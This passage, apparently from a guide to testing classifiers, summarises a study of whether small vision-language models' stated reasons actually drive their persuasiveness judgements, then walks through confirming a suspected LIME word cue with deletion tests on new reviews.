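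The models' reasons showed that they often took a shortcut, treating an object related to the message as proof that the image was persuasive. One model called an image persuasive because it showed a kitchen with a coffee machine, although people had found the image unpersuasive. When the models had to give reasons before answering, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on persuasive and unpersuasive images) fell for three of the four, by up to 8.3 points.

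Lee and colleagues then measured three properties of the stated reasons:

- **Groundedness:** whether the image contains what the reasons describe. GPT-6 Astra judged this, with a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent against human judgements.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer follows from the reasons. GPT-5 judged this and almost always agreed with people.
- **Sensitivity:** whether the model becomes less sure of its answer when an image editor weakens the evidence it gave.

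Only sensitivity tests whether the answer responds to the evidence. The researchers calculated it from the model's probabilities for its original answer:

change = log(probability with the original image) − log(probability with the edited image)

A result above zero counts as sensitive, which is a lenient threshold because even a tiny fall in probability is enough. People also judged that only about 75 per cent of the edits had worked as intended. The researchers ran the same test with random edits as a control and concluded that the measure reflects the evidence in the stated reasons, not just a reaction to editing.

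Training on reasons written by larger models raised average groundedness from 61.5 to 79.3 per cent and average consistency by about 9 points, and made the models much better at the task. The trained models described the images better and reached answers that fitted those descriptions. But sensitivity was highest before this training, meaning that the trained models' answers depended somewhat less on the details they mentioned. The researchers suggest that the training examples taught the models to mention minor details along with the important ones.

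On this evidence, a tester should not assume that a stated reason is what decided the answer. The study used small models on a subjective task with about 206 test examples, so the rates may not apply to larger systems. Lee and colleagues also caution that their measures cannot establish which reasoning led to an answer. A stated reason can still suggest something to test, as the coffee machine does.

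### From a suspected cue to a confirmed one

The defensible way to use an explanation is to take a possible cue from it, then change the input to test whether the prediction depends on that cue. Suppose a tester runs LIME on 2,000 reviews that a classifier correctly labels negative, and "through" is among the five highest-scoring words in 300 of them. "Through" is not on the tester's list of relevant evidence, so it becomes a suspected cue.

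The tester should write down the expected result and then test it on new reviews, because a word chosen for its high scores in one sample may have scored high partly by chance. Suppose the new sample has 300 correctly labelled negative reviews that contain both "through" and "with". Deleting "through" changes 54 predictions to positive, while deleting "with" changes 9. Four reviews change in both cases, so 50 change only when "through" is deleted and 5 only when "with" is deleted. The difference is 45 reviews, or 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The classifier therefore depends on "through" more than the loss of a common word would explain.

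As with a suspected cue in a photograph, the tester can also insert the word "through" into reviews of the other class. If few labels change, the tester can compare the class scores.

Predictions with plausible explanations also need checking, or the tester will find only the shortcuts that the attribution method reveals. For a random sample of these predictions, the tester can delete all the words that make the review negative, much like covering the object in a photograph. If the classifier still predicts "negative" with high confidence, the prediction fails the test, regardless of LIME's scores.

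The tester should report suspected and confirmed cases separately. The tester can report that deleting "through" changed 18 per cent of the new predictions, compared with 3 per cent for the control word. The 300 reviews in which LIME first highlighted "through" are still only suspected cases until the tester has run the same deletion test on them.
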